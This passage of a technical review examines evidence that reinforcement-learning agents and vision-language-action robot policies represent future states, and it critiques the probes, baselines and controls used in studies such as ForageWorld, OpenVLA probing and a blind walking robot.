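Reinforcement learning trains a network by trial and error to collect more reward. The Sokoban and chess networks see the whole board, but many other agents trained this way see only part of their surroundings and have to infer the rest. The most careful measurements on these agents concern the present state. Results about the future are rarer, and most of them lack a comparison with the full present state.

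### Belief states in recurrent Q-learners

Lambrechts and colleagues trained recurrent networks by Q-learning, in which the network estimates how much reward will follow each action. They chose tasks whose rules they knew, so they could calculate the belief state at every step exactly or approximate it by tracking a large sample of possible states. They then estimated the mutual information between the belief state and the network's hidden state by training a second network to detect any dependence between the two.

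In one task, the agent walks along a corridor to a junction, where one of two arms holds treasure. A sign at the start shows which arm, but after that the agent observes only whether it is in the corridor or at the junction. The corridor's 51 squares and the two possible layouts make 102 states. A successful agent visits them equally often, so identifying the current one takes $\log_2 102$, or 6.67 bits. The best networks' hidden states carried about 6.5 bits of information about the current state. The latest observation alone would supply only 0.3 bits, so nearly all of this information came from memory.

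An agent could find the treasure with one bit of memory. It can go right whenever it observes the corridor and use the bit to choose which way to turn at the junction. Q-learning requires more because the network has to estimate the discounted reward. The treasure is worth 4, and each step of delay multiplies that by 0.98, so the correct estimate rises from 1.46 at the start of the corridor to 4 at the junction. To output these estimates, the network has to track the agent's position in the corridor. This may be why no network with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. Lambrechts and colleagues expect similar results from networks trained to output actions directly, but in this maze such a network could succeed with a single bit of memory.

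The 6.5 bits fit a future state as well as they fit the present one. A successful agent moves one square to the right at every step, so a hidden state that identifies its present square also identifies its square five steps later. Lambrechts and colleagues also used tasks in which the present state does not fully determine the future one. In a second version of the maze, the agent moved in a random direction on 30% of its steps. In another task, a hiker crossed a mountain with only noisy altitude readings, in some runs without knowing which way it was facing. These tasks would suit a comparison between present and future states, but the researchers compared the hidden state only with the belief about the present.

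Networks with more information about the belief state also earned more reward. The correlation was 0.82 in the first maze and between 0.55 and 0.60 in the noisier tasks. These correlations are weak evidence that the agents used the information, because the comparison pools networks from all stages of training, and both information and reward rise during training.

In a more convincing experiment, Lambrechts and colleagues added variables that drifted at random and had no effect on the reward, and gave the agent noisy readings of them. During training, the hidden state's information about these variables fell while its information about the useful ones rose. A general growth in the network's memory could not produce both trends. The result is also a reason not to read too much into a failed readout, since the agent may have discarded a variable its task did not require.

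Other evidence that controllers track the present state comes from a simpler system. Huang, Singh and Rajan (2024), in *Learning Dynamics and Geometry in Recurrent Neural Controllers*, trained a 64-unit recurrent network to balance a pendulum upright. When the network received only the pendulum's angle, its hidden states formed a ring during training, with each position on the ring corresponding to an angle. The ring had a resting point that moved towards the upright angle during training, and the closer it came, the more reward the network earned. However, a pendulum turns only slightly between steps, so the ring would look almost the same whether it was coloured by the present angle or the next one. The ring is therefore better evidence that the network represents the angle than that it represents the present angle rather than the next.

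### An error curve from ForageWorld

The published result closest to a full error curve comes from ForageWorld, a foraging game built by Simmons-Edler and colleagues. An agent has to find food and water, avoid predators and sleep in an arena of 96 by 96 squares, but it sees only the 9 by 11 squares around it. Every episode has a new arena. The researchers trained the agent's 512-unit recurrent network to survive and also penalised errors in the output that reports its present position.

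The researchers fitted a separate ridge readout for each horizon and tested it on the last quarter of each episode. They could decode the agent's position relative to its starting point better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. Accuracy improved during training and was somewhat higher in networks from which they had removed about 90% of the connections. They interpret the results as evidence of long-range memory and planning.

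Whether that follows depends on what "chance" means here. The paper describes its chance level as the average displacement per time step, which most naturally means a guess that ignores the hidden state and gives the agent's average distance from the start. A readout of the present position would beat this guess at long horizons without any forecast. If the agent's positions were spread evenly over the arena, always guessing the centre would give an RMSE of 39 squares. An agent that moves at most one square per step is at most 39 squares away after 39 steps, so its present position is at least as good a guess at any horizon up to 39 steps.

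The range is longer if the agent turns back or rests, and these agents slept on 26% of their steps. An agent that moved in a random direction on three quarters of its steps would typically be only about 9 squares from where it started after 100 steps. Real foraging falls between this random movement and a straight line. A hidden state that held only the present position could therefore produce above-chance decoding at 50 to 100 steps, for both past and future positions, as in the crosswind example.

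The baseline could also mean the average distance the agent travels over the horizon, which is roughly the error from predicting that the agent stays where it is. That would be harder to beat, but a readout could still do so by shifting the present position towards the middle of the arena, because an agent near a wall can only move along it or away from it. Beating either version of the baseline therefore doesn't rule out extrapolation from the present position.

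Two other results from the same study make extrapolation more likely. First, decoding fell to chance at past and future horizons when the investigators trained agents without the penalty on the position output. That penalty trains the network to output only its current position. If the agents had been encoding future positions to plan, some of that information might have remained without the penalty. The argument isn't conclusive, because an agent could plan using landmarks instead of coordinates, and decoding coordinates would then not detect the plan.

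Readouts of position relative to the agent's own body stayed at chance. If their target was the agent's future position relative to its position at the time, they are close to the displacement test, which removes the present position from the target. A planned route should help to predict such a displacement. However, the test is hard to pass because the body's axes turn with the agent. A network might separately encode a move ten squares north and the direction the agent is facing, and a linear readout could not combine the two. Decoding displacement along the arena's fixed axes would avoid this problem.

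Simmons-Edler and colleagues also compared the readout weights at different horizons. Readouts of the past and the future relied on overlapping groups of units at short horizons and on more distinct groups at longer ones. This could reflect separate stores for memory and plans. But even when the hidden state holds only the present, refitted weights shift between units as the horizon grows, as they did in the oscillator example.

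The agents' behaviour shows that they remember useful facts about the arena. The investigators analysed 7,978 choices of which food patch to revisit, measured 50 steps before the agent ate there. The agents preferred patches they had visited recently and where they had seen more food, and they tended to avoid patches where they had met predators. When an agent is heading to a remembered patch, its future position depends on its destination as well as its present position. This makes anticipation plausible, but it doesn't show that the hidden state encodes the destination in a form the readouts used.

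Agents trained without the position output performed worse in large arenas but not in small ones, which suggests that representing their present position helps them navigate. The penalty may also have changed other features of the network, so editing the represented position in a trained agent would be a more direct test.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues logged the hidden state, position and action at every step, which provides most of the data needed for a better error curve. An investigator could fit a baseline that uses position, recent movement and the current action, then measure how much adding the hidden state improves its predictions. However, the logs lack the exact locations of all trees, rocks and lakes, so an improvement might only mean that the network had received input about an obstacle missing from the baseline. An investigator could address this problem with matched runs, in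 which two copies of the agent reach the same square of the same arena after finding food in different places.

### Readouts of future events

Position changes gradually, so a readout can predict future position well by copying the current one. Copying is less useful for predicting a sudden event, such as an attack. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) describes readouts that predict future events and rewards for OpenAI Five, a team of agents that played the video game Dota 2. The readouts were small nonlinear networks that used the agent's recurrent hidden state to estimate the time until a given event or the reward still to come. The researchers reasoned that the hidden state should contain information about later events because it was one of the few places where the agent could keep a plan over longer stretches of play.

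A readout could predict some future events by extrapolating from the present. For example, a badly damaged building is likely to fall soon, so a readout could use its present condition to estimate when it will fall. Testing for this requires a comparison with a readout of the same kind that receives the full current game state.

A more recent study shows how much such comparisons can change the interpretation. In *Predictive Allostatic Organization in Recurrent and Spiking Agents Under Partial Observability*, Hayes (2026) trained agents to collect three resources and avoid three threats on a 7 by 7 grid before their energy ran out. Some agents used ordinary recurrent networks, and others used spiking networks, whose units communicate in brief pulses as nerve cells do. Each agent received noisy directions to the nearest resource and threat, its energy level and a few other readings. Hayes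 also built a "trace", a fading record of recent observations, into the input.

Hayes first used activity from early in an episode to predict whether the agent would later finish the task safely and efficiently. Readouts of one spiking agent's internal activity had an AUC of 0.80, compared with about 0.5 for readouts fitted to shuffled labels. This score alone is not clear evidence that the activity encodes a predicted future, because readouts of the agents' inputs predicted success about as well or better. Averaged over agents, the AUC was 0.760 for internal activity, 0.757 for the observations alone, and 0.841 for the trace alone, which is a hand-built record of the past. An early observation can reveal an easy episode, such as one with a resource nearby, and this may be most of what the readouts detected.

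The agents' internal activity was less informative about specific events within the next five steps than about whether energy was low at the time. The AUC was 0.60 for reaching a resource, 0.65 for consuming one and 0.58 for hitting a threat, compared with 0.91 for low energy. Hayes concludes that the agents represent broad situations, such as being short of energy, better than the timing of particular events.

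That conclusion may be right, but the gap between 0.91 and 0.60 does not establish it. Energy is one of the agent's inputs, so decoding it shows only that the network retained that input. The future events also depend on noise and on the agent's later moves, so even a readout given the true positions of everything on the grid might not reach a much higher AUC. Fitting such a readout would show how predictable the events are and whether the hidden state adds anything to the current positions, since a resource two squares away already makes contact within five steps likely.

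Hayes disabled parts of the trained agents. Removing the trace cut the success rate by 0.31 on average, and preventing the spiking units from carrying their charge from one step to the next cut it by 0.45, so the agents depended on memory. But the success rate and the readout's accuracy both fell in only 13 of 55 combinations of agent and disabled part. Hayes notes that a damaged agent can become more predictable, because it may fail in the same way every time. Accurate decoding of an outcome is therefore poor evidence that an agent is using a forecast of that outcome.

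### Observational dropout

An investigator can give the agent an internal model whose output can be inspected, instead of fitting a readout after training. Freeman, Metz and Ha (2019) did this in *Learning to Predict Without Looking Ahead*, without training the model to predict. Their agent had two networks, a model and a policy. The model took the previous observation and action and produced a new observation. The policy chose an action from whatever observation it received.

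At each step, the policy received the real observation with probability $p$, called the peek probability. Otherwise it received the model's output, and it was not told which of the two it had received. The model then made its next prediction from whichever one the policy had received. Freeman and colleagues call this method observational dropout. They trained the policy and the model only to increase the reward, so the training did not directly penalise inaccurate predictions.

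The model's output replaces an observation of the present, as the Kalman filter's estimate does while the car is in the tunnel. A good model of this kind shows that an agent can learn to predict in order to know the present state, but not that the agent represents a state further ahead.

In the first task, cart-pole, the agent moves a cart to swing a hanging pole upright and keep it there. The agent could still do this at a peek probability of 10%, which gave it a real observation every ten steps on average. At 5%, it succeeded about half the time.

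The two networks could have succeeded at a low peek probability by developing a code that only they shared, without the model learning how the pole moves. To test this, Freeman and colleagues discarded the policy, trained a new one entirely inside the model, and ran it on the real cart. Models trained with peek probabilities of about 3% to 5% worked best, and some of the policies trained inside them swung the real pole up and balanced it briefly. Because these policies had trained without any contact with the real cart, the models must have captured part of its dynamics. At high peek probabilities, agents performed the task well, but their models were of little use for training a new policy. An agent that sees nearly every step doesn't need an accurate model, so training doesn't produce one.

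The models were also visibly wrong. In one of them, the pole balanced at a slant, and a policy trained in that model eventually let the real pole fall. Even so, some of these models produced better policies than a model of the same size trained explicitly to predict the next observation. The advantage disappeared when the explicitly trained model was ten times wider.

The second task, a grid world, makes it easier to see what the model computes. An agent collects apples and avoids fires, and it sees only the squares around it. If it steps right, everything in view should shift one square left, and a new column should appear on the right. Freeman and colleagues took a typical model trained at a peek probability of 75% and correlated its output with the true next view over 1,000 random steps in each direction. The output matched the next view when the agent moved down or right, but not when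 it moved in the other directions. Freeman and colleagues say two directions are enough for the task.

This result avoids two of the usual problems. The investigators compared the model's own output with the next view, so a probe could not have supplied the forecast. Copying the old view would not have worked either, because the apples and fires were placed at random and one square's contents are little help in predicting its neighbour's. The newly visible row or column also provides a check on timing, because the model had no information about those squares. Its output showed little correlation with them.

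Whether the model's outputs resembled the next view depended on its design. The model just described was convolutional. It applied the same small calculation to every part of the view, which makes a shift easy to express. A second design connected every input to every output. Policies using it performed almost as well, but its outputs bore no recognisable relation to the next view. Freeman and colleagues compare these outputs to the hidden state of a recurrent network, which can be useful to a policy without resembling an observation. A readout of such a model could fail even though the agent acts well on its output.

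In the third task, the agent steered a simulated race car using camera images that a separate network had compressed to 16 numbers each. It could still get around the track with occasional mistakes when it missed 70% of the images. When decoded into pictures, the model's output tracked small movements of the car relative to the road and sometimes showed an approaching bend. During a long gap between real images, it also showed a bend that did not exist, until the next image corrected it. The output tended not to reflect the car's forward motion unless a turn was in view.

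These pictures are weaker evidence than the grid-world correlations, because consecutive images of a road are so similar that a copy of the previous one would also look convincing. A more useful test was to freeze the model and train a simple linear controller on the activity of its ten hidden units. Some of these controllers drove well. The average score was highest for models trained with a peek probability of about 40%, so a moderate need to fill gaps seems to have produced the most useful features. But a linear controller can also drive well from features of the present, so the test does not show whether the hidden units represent the present or the predicted future.

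### When a wrong model is good enough

Freeman and colleagues give a mathematical reason why an agent can succeed with an inaccurate model. Consider a pole that is already nearly upright on a heavy cart. For a small tilt $\theta$, and with suitable units for the push $u$, its motion follows

$$\ddot\theta = c\,\theta + u$$

where $c$ is gravity divided by the pole's length, or about 10 for a pole one metre long. Suppose the controller pushes against both the tilt and its rate of change, with $u = -a\theta - b\dot\theta$. The motion becomes

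$$\ddot\theta = (c-a)\,\theta - b\,\dot\theta$$

and the pole returns to upright whenever $a$ is greater than $c$ and $b$ is positive.

Now suppose the agent's model uses $c = 20$, which makes its forecasts poor. If nothing pushes the real pole, a tilt of 0.1° grows to 1.2° in a second, but the model predicts 4.4°. A policy trained in this model might learn $a = 30$ and $b = 5$, which balance the pole in the model and also balance the real pole, because 30 is greater than 10 as well. But the policy can fail if the model's $c$ is too low. With $c = 5$, $a = 8$ would balance the pole in the model, but the real pole would fall.

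Freeman and colleagues took this to an extreme by choosing all the model's coefficients at random. They then found a controller that stabilised the random model and applied that controller to a realistic pole. It often worked, even though the model contained no information about that pole. They point out that few tasks can be solved with such an inaccurate model, and that swinging the pole up is not one of them. Still, the example shows that good control does not imply accurate internal forecasts.

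### Predicting an agent's next five actions

*Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) reports how much prediction improves when the hidden state is added to the full present state and the current action. None of the preceding studies of future states and events reports this. Chung and colleagues trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban and tried to predict what each would do over its next five steps. Two of them, MuZero and Thinker, plan explicitly by trying out moves in a learned simulator before acting. The third, DRC, has no simulator but has a recurrent design that appears to plan, which Bush and colleagues later examined with edits. The fourth, IMPALA, had no recurrence in this study and served as the non-planning agent.

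For each agent, Chung and colleagues trained one predictor on the present board and the current action, and another that also received the agent's inner state. For MuZero, the inner state was the line of play its search had explored most often. For Thinker, it was all the lines the agent had tried, and for the other two agents it was hidden-layer activity. A prediction counted as correct only if all five actions were right.

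With 50,000 training steps, adding MuZero's plan raised a predictor's accuracy from 40% to 87%. Thinker showed a similar gain. The hidden activity of DRC and IMPALA gave moderate gains. Chung and colleagues suggest that this activity helped either because it contains a plan or because it describes the board in a form that is easier for a predictor to learn from. They don't decide between the two.

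For IMPALA, the set-up supports the second explanation. The agent had no memory, always chose its highest-rated action, and played a game without chance events, so the present board determined its next five actions. The hidden activity was also computed from the board, so it could make information about those actions easier to extract but could not add any. This may have involved calculating some later moves, but it need not have. DRC's hidden state carries over from earlier steps, so it could hold a choice that the present board does not determine. The predictor's gain does not distinguish between these possibilities, and the edits to DRC agents give better evidence of a stored plan.

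We know that MuZero plans, so the rise from 40% to 87% shows how much a readable plan can improve on predictions from the present state. MuZero's search also starts from the present board, so most of what the plan adds is calculation that the predictor would otherwise have to do itself.

#### Actions and events

Chung and colleagues also painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and tried to predict whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. The plans of MuZero and Thinker helped with this prediction too, but the hidden activity of DRC and IMPALA did not. Chung and colleagues suggest that these agents ignored the blue square because it did not affect their reward, which fits the loss of irrelevant information that Lambrechts and colleagues observed.

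This explanation seems incomplete, because the predictor also received the board, with the blue square on it. If it could decode the agent's intended path from the hidden activity, it could have determined whether that path crossed the square, even if the agent had not registered the colour. Bush and colleagues could decode such paths square by square with a simple probe. The predictor used by Chung and colleagues instead compressed each layer's activity to 128 numbers before combining it with the board, which may have lost the exact path. The negative result may therefore be due more to the predictor than to the agents.

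#### Forecasts from outside the agent

In a second method, Chung and colleagues trained a separate simulator of the game, ran DRC and IMPALA inside it for five steps, and gave the predictor the result instead of the agents' inner state. With an accurate simulator, this predicted the two agents' behaviour better than MuZero's and Thinker's plans had predicted their own. IMPALA's actions were thus highly predictable, although it is the agent least likely to plan. The forecast came from the simulator, much as a probe's forecast comes from its weights.

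Chung and colleagues then made the simulators less accurate by shrinking the simulator's network, replacing a quarter of the agent's actions with no action, or displaying the player slightly away from its true position. The planning agents' own plans generally lost less accuracy in predicting actions than the outside simulations did. An agent tends to follow its plan even when the plan is based on an inaccurate model of the game, whereas an inaccurate simulation can put an agent in situations it never met in training, where it behaves differently. Neither method was consistently better in predictions about the blue square.

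With a poor simulator, MuZero's plan still predicted the agent's actions well, but predicted where it would end up less reliably. A readout of future position mixes these two kinds of information, and a test whose baseline includes only the current action cannot separate them over several steps. Degrading the agent's own model, as Chung and colleagues did, can separate them.

### Controls applied and missing

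The table lists the control that does most for each result and the one it most needs.

| Result | Strongest control | Missing control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief states in Q-learners, Lambrechts and colleagues | Irrelevant variables, about which information fell during training | A comparison with past and future states |
| Position 50 to 100 steps away, Simmons-Edler and colleagues | Agents trained without the position output | Present position, movement and action in the baseline |
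| Later success, Hayes | Readouts of the observations and the trace alone | The gain from adding internal activity to both |
| Events within five steps, Hayes | Disabling parts of the trained agent | A readout of the full present state |
| Model learned from reward, cart-pole, Freeman and colleagues | A new policy trained inside the model and tested outside it | Edits to the model's output while the agent acts |
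| Model learned from reward, car racing, Freeman and colleagues | A linear controller trained on the model's hidden units | A comparison with an unchanged image |
| Next five actions, Chung and colleagues | Present board and current action in the baseline | Edits to the inner states of the agents tested |

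## Results from robot policies

A vision-language-action policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a network that already relates images to text and train it to imitate recorded demonstrations. The network divides each image into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token, which its layers process. Because the image shows where the arm and objects are, a readout of the present scene can succeed even if the network does little more than pass on its input. A readout of the scene one step later can do almost as well, so it is more informative to test whether the network's activity predicts how the scene will change.

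### Scene changes decoded from OpenVLA

Molinari and colleagues ran this test on OpenVLA, a policy with 7 billion parameters. They used 400 episodes from LIBERO, a collection of simulated manipulation tasks in four sets. For each image they averaged the patch embeddings into a single vector, the scene embedding $e_t$. They then trained probes on the network's activity at layers 7, 15, 22 and 30 to predict the change $e_{t+K} - e_t$ over the next $K$ steps. The table gives the best probe's R² on test data.

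| Task set | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=10$ | $K=30$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

Layer 7 gave the best results one step ahead, and layers 15 and 22 gave the best results at 10 and 30 steps. Layer 30 was the weakest. One step ahead, its linear probe had a positive R² in only one of the four task sets.

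For comparison, Molinari and colleagues fitted probes to $e_t$ alone. Probes given the network's activity, with or without $e_t$, did better in every task set and at every $K$. The researchers also shuffled the labels 100 times for each of the 123 probes with a positive R², and none of the shuffled versions predicted the change. They conclude that OpenVLA has developed a world model, an internal model of how its environment changes, although it was trained only to imitate.

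#### Regression to the mean and the baseline

Regression to the mean can account for part of the rise with $K$, but probably not all of it. In the crosswind example, this effect let the present wind explain up to half of the variance in its own change, and all four values at 30 steps are above one half. However, that limit applies to a variable that varies around a fixed average. A robot arm moves from a starting pose towards an object in every run, so a probe can also learn the usual course of a task.

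Another reason for the rise, according to Molinari and colleagues, is that noise dominates the change over a single step, while the signal builds up over longer intervals. This doesn't require the network to forecast anything either. They also report that R² fell beyond about 100 steps because distant changes are harder to predict. But the episodes averaged 167 steps, so at that distance most steps have no later image to pair with, and those that do come from the early parts of episodes.

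The comparison with $e_t$ is better evidence than the trend, because a probe can extrapolate from $e_t$ too. In 12 of the 16 cases in the table, the best probe received both $e_t$ and the network's activity, so the comparison resembles the gain over the present state. But $e_t$ is far from a full description of the present state, because averaging over patches discards much of the information about where things are. The network's layers combine information across patches before the averaging, so their activity may retain, for example, the distance between the gripper and a mug. That distance is part of the present state, but it helps to predict what the arm will do.

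A flexible probe might recover some of this information from $e_t$, but 400 episodes were too few to fit one well. Linear probes beat the nonlinear ones in 42 of 48 comparisons, so the nonlinear probes were a weak baseline.

A theorem in the same paper also supports the explanation that the probe does the forecasting. It shows that, under a fixed policy and certain idealised conditions, a linear function of enough sufficiently varied features of the present can forecast any quantity $K$ steps ahead, even if the network that supplies those features does not compute a forecast. The theorem therefore implies that probes would also succeed on a rich description of the present.

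Results from ordinary image encoders are consistent with this. In *The Right Future for Action*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted linear probes to three encoders on LIBERO images, none of them a robot policy, to predict how each encoder's features would change from its features of the present image. R² was 0.40 for VGGT, whose training emphasised geometry, 0.15 for V-JEPA2, which learned by predicting video, and 0.13 for DINOv2, which learned to distinguish the contents of images. These values are not directly comparable with OpenVLA's because the probes had different targets. But they show that a positive R² for change does not require a policy, and that it can be higher for an encoder trained on geometry than for one trained to predict.

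#### The missing action control

Molinari and colleagues also left the action out of the baseline. A network could therefore beat $e_t$ by encoding only its next action, so their results cannot distinguish this from forecasting the scene.

Gu and colleagues measured how closely actions and scene changes are connected. They predicted the robot's next 32 actions from V-JEPA2's features of the present image, with an R² of 0.432. Adding the observed change in those features up to one future time raised R² to 0.538, and also adding the change up to another future time raised it to 0.584. The other two encoders showed similar gains. Gu and colleagues call this a diagnostic because a working policy cannot see future images.

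The gain is unsurprising, since later images show what the arm did. It matters here because conditional mutual information is symmetric:

$$I(\text{actions};\ \text{change} \mid \text{present}) = I(\text{change};\ \text{actions} \mid \text{present})$$

If the observed change adds information about the actions beyond the present features, then the actions add the same amount of information about the change. A policy that represented its upcoming actions, and nothing else about the future, would therefore predict how a LIBERO scene will change better than present features do. Molinari and colleagues found this advantage, though they measured it with a different set of features.

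Their comparison of training stages doesn't resolve the ambiguity. An early checkpoint of OpenVLA had little advantage over the embedding baseline, and versions fine-tuned on LIBERO had a smaller advantage than the original. The researchers interpret this as evidence that broad pretraining matters for a world model. But if the advantage reflected a model that the policy uses to act, we might expect fine-tuning on the LIBERO tasks to increase the advantage.

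Molinari and colleagues suggest translating the decoded change into readable features, such as a mug leaving the table, so that a person or an automatic check could veto an action before the robot carries it out. But if the probe does the forecasting, those features would describe what usually follows such a scene, which may differ from what the policy is about to do.

### Training a policy to look 0.8 seconds ahead

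Kim and colleagues changed a policy's training and measured which readouts improved. They fine-tuned five copies of a pretrained policy, $\pi_{0.5}$, on 398 demonstrations of a real robot arm picking up objects and opening a pot, and kept another 44 episodes for the readouts. All five copies learned to imitate the demonstrations, and four also learned to predict how features of the main camera's image would change over the next 0.8 s.

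The four policies differed in which part of the network made the prediction. In the "vision-token" policy, each patch's token predicted the change at that patch, so prediction errors trained the image tokens directly. In the other three, 16 or 256 extra tokens made the prediction, and errors reached the image tokens only through attention. One of the two policies with 256 extra tokens also gave each of them a fixed positional link to its patch. The table omits this policy because its readouts were similar to those of the other 256-token policy.

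Kim and colleagues froze the policies and fitted ridge readouts to the average of each policy's image tokens.

| Readout | Imitation only | 16 extra tokens | 256 extra tokens | Vision tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gripper width 0.8 s ahead, R² | 0.435 | 0.606 | 0.561 | 0.688 |
| Joint motion 0.8 s ahead, R² | 0.647 | 0.735 | 0.701 | 0.749 |
| Present joint angles, R² | 0.906 | 0.909 | 0.883 | 0.902 |
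| Present container position, error in mm | 57.0 | 53.5 | 49.5 | 49.2 |
| Present object position, error in mm | 58.0 | 56.1 | 60.5 | 54.1 |

R² for the future gripper width rose by 0.25, while R² for the present joint angles stayed near 0.90. A general gain in decodability would have raised both. The container's position also became easier to decode, but that can't explain the gripper result, because the policy with 256 extra tokens located the container just as well and predicted the gripper's future width less accurately.

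The vision-token policy's lead over the imitation-only policy also depended on the horizon. For gripper width, the lead was largest at 0.8 s, the horizon used in the extra training, and by 2.4 s it was too small to distinguish from zero. At 0.8 s it was 0.252 in the image tokens, which the extra training targeted directly, but only 0.021 in the tokens for the written instruction. The OpenVLA results show no comparable pattern, since their R² rose with the horizon in every task set.

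These results make it less likely that the forecasts are extrapolated from a better description of the present, but they don't rule it out. The readouts of the present cover the joints and the objects but not the gripper's width, and a forecast of its later width would naturally start from its current width. Reading out the width at horizon zero would fill this gap. Kim and colleagues also trained each of these policies only once.

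The action confound also remains, because the gripper's width in 0.8 s depends mostly on the commands that the policy is about to send. Training to predict future images may have added information about upcoming movements to the image tokens, since the demonstrator's arm is visible in those images. The readouts support the claim that the tokens hold more information about the near future, but they don't show how much of that information concerns the robot's own actions.

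#### Futures from the wrong scene

Kim and colleagues ran a control in simulation to separate the effect of the target from the effect of extra training. They trained a vision-token policy on futures taken from other scenes, so its patches still had to make predictions, but the targets no longer matched what the camera showed. They then fitted readouts for an object's present position and its displacement over the next 16 steps, in scenes where they had moved the objects to unfamiliar places.

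| Readout, R² | Imitation only | Future from another scene | True future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present object position | 0.413 | 0.539 | 0.545 |
| Future object displacement | 0.360 | 0.419 | 0.504 |

The mismatched futures improved the readout of present position almost as much as the true ones. Something about making a prediction at every patch helped the network track where things were, regardless of what it predicted. For displacement, mismatched futures produced about two fifths of the gain, and the rest required the true future. The two fifths could come from better information about the present, from which the readout extrapolates.

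Success rates rose and fell with the displacement readout. Across several kinds of task changes, the imitation-only policy succeeded in 59.5% of trials, the policy trained on true futures in 66.3%, and the policy trained on mismatched futures in 59.2%. Training on mismatched futures had improved the representation of the present but had not made the policy more robust. Among 12 trained networks, the displacement readout had a correlation of 0.82 with success when objects were in unfamiliar places. Kim and colleagues do not treat this correlation as proof of a causal role, and the 12 networks come from only four kinds of training.

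On the real robot, the vision-token policy succeeded in 71% of trials with a blurred camera or an unfamiliar pot layout, compared with 46% for the imitation-only policy.

### Choosing the time of the target

Gu and colleagues built a policy whose action-producing part receives all its visual information through 32 tokens. During training, extra outputs used these tokens to predict V-JEPA2's features, and the researchers varied which moment those features came from. They tested the policies on LIBERO and on LIBERO-Plus, which changes things such as the camera angle, lighting and object layout.

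| Target for the 32 tokens | Success on LIBERO, % | Success on LIBERO-Plus, % |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.9 | 24.0 |
| Present features | 95.2 | 49.0 |
| Features at one later time | 98.5 | 72.4 |
| Features at two later times | 99.2 | 87.3 |

All four policies do well on the standard tasks. On the altered tasks, predicting the present adds 25 points, and predicting two future times instead adds another 38. The policy with no target for its tokens still learned to predict video elsewhere in the network, but this did little for its robustness. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' finding that a prediction target helps most when it trains the part of the network that the policy uses to choose its actions.

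The present and future versions in the table differ in more than the time they predict. For future times, the tokens had to predict both the later features and their change from the present. For the present, that change is zero, so the second target added nothing to learn. A fairer comparison is with a version that predicted the features at two later times but not the change, which succeeded in 74.9% of trials. About 26 percentage points of the difference therefore come from moving the target into the future, and another 12 from also predicting the change.

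These success rates show that a future target improved the policy, but not which moment the policy's tokens represent. Gu and colleagues examined the tokens and found that two images with similar tokens usually preceded similar arm movements. The average similarity was 0.79, compared with 0.54 without a target and 0.01 for random pairs. But scenes that look alike also tend to lead to similar movements, so this result does not show whether the tokens represent the present or the future.

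Gu and colleagues also added random noise to the tokens while the policy was acting. At the highest noise level, the success rate fell by 6.6 percentage points. This confirms that the policy relies on the tokens but, as they point out, it does not isolate the role of the tokens' information about the future.

### A blind robot that learns about stairs by kicking them

The camera in these studies gives the policy most of the present state at once. *SleepWalking* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied walking robots that have no camera and must infer the terrain from their own movements. Their policy receives the joint angles and velocities, the body's rotation and tilt, the previous action and a few other signals, 50 times a second. It detects a staircase only when a foot strikes the first step and the joints move differently from usual.

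The policy is a recurrent network. During its training, a second network, the decoder, used the policy's hidden state to predict the body's velocity, noise-free sensor readings and a grid of 54 ground heights near the robot, all at the next control step, 20 ms later. Pan and colleagues removed the decoder after training, so the robot never acts directly on these predictions.

Pan and colleagues then fitted linear probes to the layers that lead to the action. At the last hidden layer of a humanoid robot's policy, the probes recovered the true ground heights with an R² of 0.54 and the decoder's reconstructed heights with an R² of 0.92. For the forward slope of the ground, the values were 0.66 and 0.93. They explain that evidence about the ground reaches the policy only after contact, and that the hidden state combines this delayed evidence into an estimate. On this account, the readout lags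 behind the present because the controller's estimate lags too.

The gap between 0.54 and 0.92 doesn't establish the delay, because an up-to-date but blurred estimate would also match the reconstruction better than it matched the true ground. The decoder computed the reconstructed heights from an earlier layer of the same policy, so the policy had all the information they contain, but the true ground includes details that a blind robot cannot detect.

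The reconstruction is blurred and tends to replace the sharp edges of stairs with a smooth slope. Pan and colleagues attribute this to training on squared error, which favours the average of all the terrains that fit the evidence, and that average is the mean of the belief state.

#### Timing the delay

Better evidence of a delay comes from following the reconstruction through a single collision with a staircase whose average slope was about 0.3 radians.

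| Time after first contact | Reconstructed ground |
|---|---|
| 0 s | Slope of 0.175 radians, with the height map still nearly flat |
| 0.42 s | Slope above 0.5 radians, well beyond the true value |
| 0.52 s | Height map with a clear upward slope |
| From 1.0 s | Slope moving towards the true value as the left foot settles on the first step |

The estimate therefore took half a second to take the right general shape and about a second to start settling, although it was trained on a target 20 ms in the future. A controller can correct for the car's sensor delay, but no calculation could have produced the right estimate here before the collision, because the robot had no reading that distinguished stairs from flat ground.

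One collision can't show how long the delay usually is. It would help to plot the error of probes fitted to the true ground at earlier and later time steps. The plot should separate the moments after a first contact from steady climbing, because the best horizon may differ. On a regular staircase, the stairs already climbed indicate where the next one will be.

A further experiment suggests such a difference. Pan and colleagues fed the reconstructed sensor readings back into the policy in place of real ones for 50 steps, or one second. The imagined robot kept climbing with alternating legs when the loop started during steady climbing, but ended in an unstable pose when it started just after the first collision. The forecast came from running the policy and the decoder together 50 times, so no single hidden state had to contain it.

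The reconstruction training helped the policy cope with harder ground, and removing all the reconstruction targets caused the largest drop in performance. Pan and colleagues argue that targets from the next step encourage the network to keep predictive information. Their experiments removed targets but did not replace next-step targets with present ones. A robot walking at 1 m/s moves only 2 cm in 20 ms, so the present and next-step ground heights would be nearly identical. The benefit may therefore come from learning to estimate the present.

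### How far the training target decides

The effect of the training horizon can be worked out mathematically in a simpler setting. In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained networks on a row of $S$ positions. Each network receives a position $s$ and a shift $a$ and must output $s+a$. Each position has its own input unit, so the input doesn't indicate which positions are neighbours. The largest permitted shift, $A$, serves as the prediction horizon.

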